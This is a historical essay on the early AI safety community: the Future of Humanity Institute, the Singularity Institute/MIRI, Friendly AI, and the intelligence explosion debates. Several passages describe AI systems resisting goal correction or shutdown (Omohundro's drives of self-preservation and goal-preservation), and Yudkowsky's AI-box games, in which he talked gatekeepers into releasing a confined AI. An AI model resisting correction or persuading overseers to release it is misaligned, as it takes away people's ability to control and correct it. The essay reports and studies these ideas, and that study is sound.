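If the future lasts a billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to ten million years. People could realistically cause only far shorter delays, so safety matters far more than speed.

The arithmetic is sound, but the argument depends on several debatable assumptions. It applies to people who add up value across all possible lives. The institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), therefore describes the conclusion as following from utilitarianism and similar views. Someone who thinks that never being born is no loss to a person can reject it. The argument also assumes that the future would be good on balance and that people can tell which actions reduce the risk. The larger *V* is, the smaller *p* can be with their product still outweighing every ordinary good, so even a far-fetched danger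 can take priority. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging". Bostrom published a paper on it in 2009, and Sandberg admits that it has "obvious implications" for research on exotic risks.

Bostrom used the phrase "astronomical waste" for the value lost through delay, which he thought mattered less than the value lost through extinction. As the argument spread, the meaning changed. Later writers typically use the phrase for the value that extinction would destroy, according to the *Astronomical waste* entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists.

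### Martin's gift and the work on enhancement

The money to start the institute came from James Martin, who had made his fortune in information technology. Bostrom heard from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, that Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford, and Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraisers. Staff used to say that sitting beside Martin at a donors' dinner had secured the funding, but Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. The institute first received a three-year grant, which with extensions came to £1.3 million by 2012, less than 2% of Martin's gift.

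The funding paid for Bostrom and three researchers. Sandberg arrived in January 2006 and lodged with Bostrom in the house of Derek Parfit, one of the leading moral philosophers of the time. Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, was another early recruit and later helped found effective altruism. Hanson became a research associate, and he and the institute's staff helped start the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006. Drexler joined in 2011. Hanson had invited Bostrom, Sandberg and Drexler to the 1998 debate, so Oxford gave an existing circle salaries, an affiliation and academic standing.

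At first the institute's staff wrote mostly about the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory. The subject interested them as transhumanists, and the European Union funded the work through a project that ran from 2006 to 2008. Sandberg recalls that the staff had to do some less relevant research "just to pay the bills", and that members of other faculties sat on the appointment panels and expected work they could recognise. Under this pressure, the small team published 40 journal papers and 43 articles and book chapters in about its first twenty months.

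Existential risk took up a growing share of the institute's work. In 2008 the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks, with Yudkowsky among the speakers, and Bostrom co-edited a book on the subject. He began another book in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence* (2014). The debate about enhancement had settled into fixed positions, and the staff had come to think that enhancement would matter less than AI in the coming years. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference devoted to AI, with speakers including Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the new company DeepMind. Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey joined in 2011 and 2012 as technical researchers on AI safety. Funding may also have contributed to this shift, since the European project had ended and Martin's school now offered a grant for research on future technologies.

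### How the institute worked

Bostrom tried to protect his staff from ordinary academic duties. They did not have to teach, and as donations grew they felt less pressure to publish in journals. They held few planning meetings, and most conversations took place around a room lined with whiteboards. Because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, the institute offered two- or three-year contracts and, by Sandberg's estimate, extended only about 30% of them. This let Bostrom take chances on unusual people but also left junior researchers dependent on his opinion of their work.

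Applicants often seemed too attached to a single narrow topic. In 2018 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt therefore started the Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years to explore. The institute could afford this because of grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Its staff grew to about 40 shortly before the pandemic.

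Sandberg compares the institute to a greenhouse. Its researchers looked for a neglected topic, showed that progress was possible, attracted others to it and then let it go. The clearest example is AI governance, the study of how laws and institutions should handle advanced AI. In 2017 Allan Dafoe started a programme on it that grew into the institute's largest team. In 2021 the team left the university to escape the Faculty of Philosophy's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The institute also helped Cambridge, where its administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the first executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which started in 2012.

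Several researchers later did influential work on AI itself. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, names three:

- **Jan Leike** helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic.
- **Owain Evans** worked with two of the research scholars on a test of whether language models give truthful answers, which major developers still use.
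- **Katja Grace** surveyed AI researchers about when they expected human-level AI, and began the project that became AI Impacts, which collects such forecasts.

The institute deserves more credit for some of this than for the rest. Evans did his work with its scholars, but Leike helped develop the training method after leaving the institute. Sandberg credits the institute with Grace's survey, while only Ough traces AI Impacts to it.

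### The dispute with the Faculty of Philosophy

The institute belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which in 2020 stopped it from hiring and raising money. The Faculty relaxed the ban from time to time, but the staff shrank, and much of the £13.3 million was never spent. Sandberg calls the process "gradual suffocation". One administrator counted 308 emails to get a single small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had approved it. Jan Kulveit, who led a project forecasting the spread of COVID-19, was offered money to extend it worldwide, but Oxford's rules made it too difficult to accept the grant and hire outside programmers. Every former member of staff Ough interviewed believed that the restrictions were meant to throttle the institute.

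Chris Timpson, who chaired the Faculty from 2018, declined to talk to Ough, so the case against the institute comes mainly from people who had worked there. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail instead of the university's system and travelled without risk assessments. They once forgot to cancel a visitor's SIM card and left the Faculty to pay the bills. When the institute asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, the university took it badly. In August 2021 Cotton-Barratt resigned with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he delegated poorly and put his own research ahead of relations with Oxford. Sandberg concedes much of this, writing that the institute "did not invest enough in university politics".

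Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the Faculty cared about well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute cared about "cool ideas that could improve the world". The institute had also grown larger than the Faculty, and most of its staff were not philosophers. The Faculty, which hired a lecturer in ancient philosophy every forty years, had reason to be wary of an institute that wanted to hire engineers within weeks.

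A scandal then weakened the institute further. In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a 1996 message to the Extropians list in which he had used a racial slur and written that black people were less intelligent than white people. Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere. Late that year the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to Bostrom, the university said it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and denied that the message played any part. In its public statement, the university said only that it had considered "the best structures for conducting our academic research".

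Neither a vendetta nor bad management alone seems to explain the institute's closure. Ough's account is the fullest, but he relies heavily on former staff, and Asterisk receives money from Open Philanthropy, the institute's largest donor. The Global Priorities Institute did similar work in a more conventional academic style, belonged to the same Faculty, and was still open when Ough's book went to press in mid-2025, which suggests that the subject alone was not the problem.

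By then some of the old staff were working together again in Oxford, outside the university. Ough writes in his book that Ord and the researcher Fin Moorhouse were at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI and also employs William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. In his article, Ough writes that Ord was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which was created with Martin's gift. Sandberg joined a new research centre in Stockholm. The Faculty has its own Human-Centered AI Lab, which Oxford announced within four months of closing the institute. The lab promised "big-picture thinking", but it had entirely new staff and a stronger interest in classical philosophy than the institute had.

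### Peer review outside the university

Most AI safety research now takes place in companies and nonprofits, and some observers think it has suffered as a result. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, argues that the field gained speed and freedom but gave up outside scrutiny and the trust that people place in universities. Transformer's main funder is also Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Researchers often publish on LessWrong or its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, which authors can join only if existing members trust them. David Krueger, a professor of AI in Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual conferences. They told him that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they did not know how to write conference papers, and that they were too busy. Specialists in language processing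 complain that newcomers to AI safety keep rediscovering existing methods.

The institute's history complicates this argument, because its staff escaped much of the pressure for peer review while they were still at Oxford. They published most heavily in journals when the institute had little money and had to satisfy academic funders. Unrestricted donations removed that need several years before the institute closed. Some work never reached outsiders. When the staff listed threats to the institute's survival in 2019, one entry was that too much of its research stayed in private Google documents. That entry received ten votes, and the most popular one received fifteen.

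*Existential Risks* was peer reviewed, but its referees may well have shared Bostrom's outlook, because the journal that published it had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. The institute faced a more demanding audience in AI researchers who doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. Its staff responded by presenting papers at the main AI conferences, where they had to persuade people with no prior sympathy for the subject.

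Peer review in AI also has serious faults. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews. Colleagues can provide criticism instead. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler challenged the institute's usual picture of a single machine pursuing its own goals, and argued that a collection of specialised AI services could provide most of the same benefits with less risk. But he published it as an institute report, and colleagues who disagree about methods may still share assumptions that an outsider would question. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that a good part of the institute's work was low quality. She thought it treated AI, disease and climate change as separate dangers when it should have studied the institutions that produce them all.

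The Faculty offered little criticism of this kind. The complaints on record are about emails, expenses and hiring, not about whether an intelligence explosion is likely or whether the arithmetic of *Astronomical Waste* should guide anyone's choices. By leaving Oxford, these researchers lost some public credibility and were less obliged to write for outsiders, but there is little sign that the Faculty's philosophers had been seriously debating their ideas.

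## The Singularity Institute and the rationalists in the Bay Area, 2000–2012

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. This was five years before Bostrom had an institute, and Yudkowsky did not have to satisfy a university faculty. The Singularity Institute spent its first years near Atlanta, and its founders meant to build a superintelligence soon.

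### A plan to outrun nanotechnology

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) called for a self-improving "seed AI" by 2010, and preferably by 2005. These were his deadlines for finishing before nanotechnological weapons could destroy humanity, not the dates he thought most likely. Volunteers would write the core of the AI as open-source software, and programmers would use it to help find errors. Companies would then build an industry around it and contribute their improvements to the project.

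A nonprofit would coordinate all this. Yudkowsky expected "Silicon Valley millionaires" to become its main funders, because even charities that ask for small gifts typically get 80% of their money from a few large donors. He hoped to avoid attention from politicians and television. If a law got in the way, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

Within weeks of founding the institute, he declared much of this obsolete because he now thought a small private team could build the seed AI without the support of an industry. He kept the idea of rich backers, and that part of the plan proved the most accurate.

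### Creating Friendly AI

In its tax filings for 2000 to 2006, the institute said its purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The capitalized "Friendly" is a technical term. Yudkowsky (2001) used it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* for any AI that is advanced enough to make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He ruled out designs that work only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, because a self-improving AI would outgrow them. He also told designers to assume that they could not restrain the AI by force.

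The book addresses the problem of correcting an AI's goals. Programmers will make mistakes when they specify those goals, so they must be able to correct them, but a machine with a fixed top goal will resist correction, for the reason Bostrom had given in 1999. Yudkowsky proposed making the AI uncertain about its own goals. It would treat what the programmers told it as evidence of what they meant, so a correction would be useful information and the AI would have no reason to resist it. The AI would have to preserve this uncertainty each time it rewrote itself.

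He wanted the AI to consider the reasons behind people's statements. In his example, two parties on an imaginary planet fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, although both ultimately want fewer accidents. An AI that copied either party's opinion might copy its mistake, while a Friendly traffic controller would find out which side was safer.

In 2002 Yudkowsky tested the assumption that people would refuse to release a confined AI. He played the AI in conversation with volunteers who were supposed to keep it locked up. Two let it out that year, and a third did in 2005. He lost two later games, and he kept the conversations secret. A few such games are weak evidence about superintelligence, but they suggest that people overestimate their own resolve.

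The book's main gap is the content of the goals. The Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI* notes that the book covers the architecture of a goal system but not what the goals should be. Yudkowsky sometimes offered "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity" as a summary, but he meant it for human listeners, who already understand such words. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, called the book the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. But in 2002 he objected that its approach would give a machine an artificial hierarchy of values. He preferred to combine explicit programming with teaching through experience.

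*Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001) profiled the 21-year-old Yudkowsky for Wired. The computer scientist Alon Halevy told Wired that reasonable intelligence was so hard to reach that friendliness would be relatively easy to solve. When the Extropians discussed the article on their mailing list, Eugene Leitl joined those who wanted to hear from Yudkowsky only when he had "running code", and Adrian Tymes agreed.

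### Yudkowsky changes his mind

At this stage Yudkowsky still saw Friendliness as a precaution. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he later identified the flaw in his old belief that a superintelligence would automatically do what was right. He had assumed without justification that "right" meant whatever argument would compel every possible mind.

By his own account, he gave up the belief while writing a science fiction story about a device that forces a chosen outcome to happen without thinking. He compared the device with human intelligence and natural selection and saw that all three push the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an "optimization process". Such a process need not be wise or moral. When he looked again at his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with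 no programs to run.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates this change in his thinking to late 2002. He writes that he had known about the danger without feeling that "Nature was allowed to kill me". Like others, he had argued that if careful people slowed down, careless ones would build AI first. He now thought that beating a rival was worthless if one's own machine then killed everybody. So he began telling people "I'm not ready to write code", which he says lowered his status among people who wanted to build AI.

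He wrote this six years later and admitted that people who were there had already corrected his memory once. His 2004 paper supports the outline but describes a more gradual change. In it he says that he made the blunder at sixteen and didn't acknowledge the problem until he was twenty, around the time he founded the institute. The institute changed even more slowly. In 2007 it made Goertzel its director of research, and in 2008 it supported the launch of OpenCog, his open-source attempt at general AI.

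Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, replied to the 2008 essay that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also argued that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so Yudkowsky's group would probably not be first and its work was unlikely to affect the future. Yudkowsky answered that safety could not be added later as a module: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." Legg was right that other groups would build the leading systems, and those systems learn in ways that the institute's early designs did not anticipate. But this did not refute Yudkowsky's answer, which was about what makes a machine safe.

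### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to fill the gap in the earlier book by proposing what a Friendly AI should aim for. He rejected any short list of moral rules, arguing that if human motivation has 245 parts and programmers successfully copy ten, the machine will violate the other 235. It might, for instance, keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. He also thought that programmers had no right to settle such questions for everyone else.

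His starting point was a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. It is actually in box B. Handing him box A would grant his request but would not help him. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for what Fred would want if he knew better, and proposed that an AI work out the volition of all humanity:

1. The AI models people's minds and works out what they would want if they knew more and thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had matured further in each other's company. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the killing drops out.
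2. It estimates how far to trust each result. A result is less reliable if it is unpredictable, if it contradicts itself, or if the present-day person could not understand it.
3. It looks for agreement, giving more weight to strong and settled wishes. A weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10%.
4. It demands more agreement before steering people towards a particular future than before ruling one out. If the results are too chaotic, it does not guess. It waits for a programmer or shuts down.
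5. It lets the outcome replace the procedure. If people's extrapolated wishes are for a different system, or for no such system at all, they get that.

The last step was meant to protect people from the programmers' mistakes. Yudkowsky also wanted a procedure that rival groups could accept. He asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were writing a superintelligence and feared getting it wrong. He would tell them to include the whole world in the extrapolation, just as they would tell him, and he took that advice himself.

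The proposal lacks a method for the first step, which Yudkowsky described only as "something complicated". It is easy to work out what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was, but much harder to work out what he would value after centuries of growth, because that may depend on which arguments he hears first and whom he meets. Two reasonable methods could give different answers, and choosing between them requires the values that the procedure is supposed to discover. Yudkowsky accepted that there might be several stable endpoints and did not mind which one people reached, provided it was "a Nice Place to Live", but the procedure does not guarantee that every endpoint would meet that condition.

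He acknowledged that the work was unfinished. Two days after writing it, he decided that his rules about agreement might make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt, and he warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. He also said that before choosing a goal, designers would have to solve the harder problem of making an AI pursue the goal they meant. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Goertzel later listed two obstacles to proving that an AI is Friendly in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*: the proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics, and somebody would have to define Friendliness formally.

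### California, Thiel and the Summits

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers. Tyler Emerson became director in March 2004, and the institute moved to the Bay Area in February 2005. That December it found the kind of backer Yudkowsky had hoped for in Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, who led a two-month campaign that matched other people's donations up to $100,000. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers before the campaign ended.

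These sums were small compared with later AI safety funding. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803 from the institute, more than the maximum of the 2006 match. The institute later recovered part of the money and made her chief compliance officer.

The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford on 13 May 2006. The speakers included Bostrom, Drexler and More from the old Extropian circle, as well as Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known popular writer on the singularity, and Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who doubted much of what Kurzweil said. The following year about 600 people met for two days at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. Reason (2007) called them "technosavants" and reported that they discussed whether a superintelligence might turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing material.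 The institute held a Summit every year until 2012, twice in New York.

The Summits gave the tiny institute an audience of entrepreneurs, scientists and journalists, and two of DeepMind's founders reached Thiel through the 2010 meeting. But the Summits also made the institute's message less clear, because Kurzweil predicted smoothly accelerating technology and a singularity around 2045, while Yudkowsky feared a sudden intelligence explosion that would go badly by default. The science writer John Horgan admits in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 assuming he was Kurzweil's disciple, and that the interview "didn't go well".

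### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Hanson launched Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning, in November 2006. Bostrom's institute at Oxford sponsored it. *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an encyclopedia entry, lists Hanson and Yudkowsky as the principal contributors until 2009. Yudkowsky wrote almost daily about probability, evolution, the meaning of words, quantum physics and AI. He finished this series, now known as the Sequences, in April 2009. By then he had started LessWrong, where readers could publish their own essays.

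The lessons were meant partly to attract talented people to the institute. Yudkowsky had already mentioned plans for a book on rationality with that aim in his 2003 message to SL4. He also had a personal reason, because clever arguments had led him to a plan that he now thought would have killed everyone. He ends his account of that mistake by saying that his training as a rationalist began there.

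*Magical Categories*, one of the 2008 essays, shows how a lesson could prepare readers for the argument about AI. In a story that Yudkowsky could never trace to a source, the US Army trains a neural network on 50 photographs of tanks hidden among trees and 50 of empty forest. The network sorts them all correctly, but it has learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Readers who accept that success in training does not show a machine has learned what its trainers meant will have little trouble believing in an AI that learns to value tiny smiley faces. The essays also alternated between subjects from day to day. The archive at GreaterWrong (2008) lists an essay on AI scientists for 28 September, one on prediction and explanation for the 29th, and the account of Yudkowsky's folly for the 30th.

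Regular readers therefore encountered the argument about AI as the next step in what they had been learning for months. Newcomers found this frustrating. One complained that he should not have to read the rest of the blog to understand why the old design would have been fatal. Tim Tyler, a frequent critic, pointed out that hundreds of posts mentioned Friendly AI but none seemed to explain to whom it would be friendly. Horgan, an admirer, wrote that Yudkowsky's essay on Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs based on evidence, helped him understand it, or "gave me the illusion" of doing so.

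The lessons also made it easy to explain disagreement as a failure of reasoning. In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky suggests that researchers worry about rivals because losing a race feels real to them and killing six billion people does not. He admits that guessing at other people's thoughts is unsafe. He may be right, but that does not address Legg's point that a slow project might have no influence. Readers also used the lessons against Yudkowsky. Phil Goetz compared the case for Friendly AI to Pascal's wager, in which a huge stake outweighs any doubt about the odds. Carl Shulman replied that asteroid impacts also threaten extinction at measurable odds, so if the risk from AI were low enough, people should work on asteroids instead.

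Many participants in the institute's Visiting Fellows Program, which began in 2009, had first heard of the institute through LessWrong. In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that teaches the same lessons. According to later surveys, the story was an initial point of contact for at least four of the institute's major donors in 2013.

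### Traffic with Oxford

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been trading ideas since the 1990s, before either of them had an institute. Bostrom cited *Creating Friendly AI* in his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, and spoke at the Oxford conference on the subject that year. One chapter covers biases that distort people's judgement of large risks. The other puts the case for Friendly AI and argues that there is no reason for an AI's intelligence to stop rising at the human level. Through Oxford, Yudkowsky, who was self-taught, gained an academic publisher and the company of established scholars, while Oxford gained the most detailed work then available on how a superintelligence's goals might go wrong.

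Stuart Armstrong was one of Yudkowsky's readers before he joined Bostrom's institute in 2011. In 2008 he commented that Yudkowsky's confession was "a useful, sobering reminder". At the institute, he defended a narrow version of the orthogonality thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist. Bostrom had stated the thesis formally, but Yudkowsky had come to accept it over years of public argument. Mainstream AI researchers also took some notice of these ideas. The 2009 edition of the field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, describes Friendly AI, according to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*.

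### From Singularity Institute to MIRI

Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011, found the institute badly organised, and was running it by November. He wanted it to concentrate on research. In May 2012 a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over its training in reasoning. That month the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky published a long criticism, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. In November the institute held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection, to study how an AI could reason reliably about uncertainty and about itself.

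The Summit no longer suited the institute, and on 6 December 2012 Singularity University, a company that Kurzweil had helped to found, announced that it was buying the event. On 30 January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dropping the word "Singularity", which had tied it to Kurzweil. Its new mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has "a positive impact", chiefly through research and advice. The founders' original ambition remained in the last clause, under which the institute would build such an intelligence itself "as necessary".

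## Philosophers and economists examine the intelligence explosion, from 2008

In 1998, Hanson asked Yudkowsky for his best argument that machine intelligence would grow explosively, and Yudkowsky replied with a list of assumptions. They argued the question again on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared, mostly in November and December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book of more than 700 pages from Yudkowsky's institute, collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

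Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected growth to speed up, and they disagreed mainly about who would share in it. Hanson extrapolated from earlier jumps in economic growth to an economy that might double every month, which would multiply output about 4,000-fold in a year. He expected many competitors to grow together, while Yudkowsky thought a single AI could leave everyone else far behind.

### Hanson's case for many competitors

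Hanson asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist reading the business plan of a company called UberTool. The company has found tools that help improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. Hanson thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what would persuade the investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

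The nearest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that his team use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart had foreseen which tools would matter, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have changed much. He still thought, as he had in 1998, that progress depends on many small insights that accumulate across a large community of makers and users.

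He then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when the first to seize a resource can easily defend it. It shrinks when firms need each other's products, follow common standards and can see what their rivals are doing. Hanson thought information had come to leak much more easily over time. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every alternative, but the gains from farming and industry were spread more evenly.

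### Yudkowsky's case for one

Yudkowsky distinguished a process from the things it improves. Natural selection produced cats and beavers, but they do not redesign natural selection, which worked in much the same way for billions of years apart from rare innovations such as sex. Scientists build on earlier science, but they think with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. In both cases, the products improved faster and faster while the process behind them hardly changed. An AI able to rewrite its own source code would improve the process too.

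He compared this to folding a graph in on itself. If a labourer pushes a wheelbarrow at constant speed, a graph of distance against time is a straight line. If the speed is proportional to the distance already travelled, the graph is an exponential curve. Yudkowsky argued that an AI too weak to understand its own code could not improve itself, just as a chimpanzee could not rewrite its own brain, but that above some threshold the improvement would keep accelerating.

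People often objected that each equal gain in intelligence might take exponentially more work than the last. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had exerted roughly constant pressure on human ancestors, and that successive improvements do not seem to have taken exponentially longer. This is evidence, but it covers only the evolution of intelligence up to the human level, which may have started far from any limit. He admitted that such comparisons were good for qualitative predictions at best.

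### What each accepted as evidence

Hanson trusted concepts that economists had tested for decades on many kinds of growth and innovation. He pointed out that Yudkowsky was relying on a new and untested theory, and thought that anyone not yet convinced by it could reasonably rely on economics. He looked for evidence that a small team had ever suddenly gained power through tools that improved each other, but could recall no such case.

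Yudkowsky wanted an account of causes. Someone might predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it killed others, but a person who knows what the poison does where nerves meet muscles could predict his death without ever having seen a poisoning. Yudkowsky thought that treating human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI as the same kind of event came close to assuming Hanson's conclusion.

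He thought a good theory should explain why earlier attempts at self-improvement had stalled. For example, a compiler translates code into machine instructions, and an optimising compiler makes those instructions run faster. It can compile its own code to make itself faster, but a second round gains nothing, because the faster compiler still produces the same instructions. To keep improving itself, a program must get better at finding improvements.

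Neither case was complete. Hanson's historical evidence came entirely from economies in which people did the inventing, and Yudkowsky expected that to change. Yudkowsky proposed a mechanism but did not estimate its strength. A contributor to the economics site Econlib agreed with Hanson about how superintelligence would arrive, if it did, but was surprised that he found it plausible at all.

### Chalmers puts the argument into premises

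Academic philosophers had mostly ignored the intelligence explosion when David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, published *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). The paper is one of the main academic treatments of the argument. Chalmers had discovered the term "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997, and he thought further about the idea after the Singularity Institute invited him to speak at its 2009 Singularity Summit.

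Chalmers used "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any person. "AI++" meant superintelligence, at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that, unless a "defeater" intervenes:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
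4. Therefore, AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

Chalmers gave two reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. For the second premise, he argued that engineers can usually improve a method that works. He noted exceptions. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot easily improve the method to produce geniuses, and making a brain simulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent.

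The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good had left this step undefended. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total increase never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow.

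Chalmers considered such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He answered that small differences in ability can have large effects. His example was Turing, who helped to invent the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. He added that the thesis has to hold only for one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

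Even with proportionality, the argument could still fail if a self-amplifying skill did not lead to gains in anything else people care about. Chalmers showed that the argument works without a general notion of intelligence if some capacity, such as programming, improves the ability to create systems with more of that same capacity. But an explosion in programming ability would matter for science or war only if scientific or military ability rose with it, and he considered a link to happiness less plausible than a link to science.

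Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a war, an accident or a shortage of energy. Others are motives, since people might prevent the research, or AI+ systems might not want successors. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely obstacle. When he raised prevention at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not attempt it, for fear that a foreign power would create AI+ first.

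The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and complained on IEET, a website about emerging technologies, that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The paper does define them, but its comparison of people with mice gives no scale for measuring a 10% difference in intelligence.

### The journal symposium

Chalmers's 2012 reply, also titled *The Singularity*, answers 26 commentaries in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. By his rough count, four commentators thought a singularity likely, eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected the idea outright. Only three of those seven engaged with his arguments in detail.

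The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that an endless series of shrinking improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because each new system must exceed the last by at least a fixed amount. That answers the logical objection, but McDermott can still doubt that improvements of that size will continue in practice.

Hanson found the conclusion too weak to be interesting. He noted that IQ scores had been rising by three points a decade and that culture was also developing, so superintelligence would arrive eventually even without AI. Chalmers calculated that three points a decade adds up to 90 points in 300 years, which might produce something like AI+ but a much smaller gap than the one between people and mice.

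Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Bostrom wrote a commentary on the argument from evolution. Intelligent observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet even if this happened on only one planet in a trillion, so their own existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Octopuses provide better evidence, because their intelligence evolved separately from human intelligence. Chalmers accepted much of this and decided to rely mainly on the argument from brain simulation.

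A teacher in an audience at Berkeley parodied the intelligence explosion argument by imagining a "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, including training teachers. Superteachers would train still better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Most people would expect the limits of pupils' brains to stop this quickly. Chalmers thought AI design might differ, because designers can change the brain itself, but he recommended the comparison as an exercise. He called it "a mild disappointment" that none of the 26 commentaries focused on the proportionality thesis.

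### What a superintelligence would want

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would develop the same "drives". According to Burden et al., these include self-preservation, self-improvement, rational behaviour, acquiring resources and resisting changes to the system's goal. For example, a machine that makes paperclips and one that cures diseases must both stay switched on to do their work, and more computing power helps both.

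Bostrom developed this idea as the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he also set out the orthogonality thesis. If orthogonality is true, nobody can count on a superintelligence having good goals, and instrumental convergence implies that even a trivial goal could lead it to compete with people for resources.

Bostrom's case for orthogonality starts by defining intelligence as "something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general". Such skill helps an agent reach a goal but does not determine what the goal is. A chess program that searches for the best move can search equally well for the worst one if a programmer reverses the sign of its scores.

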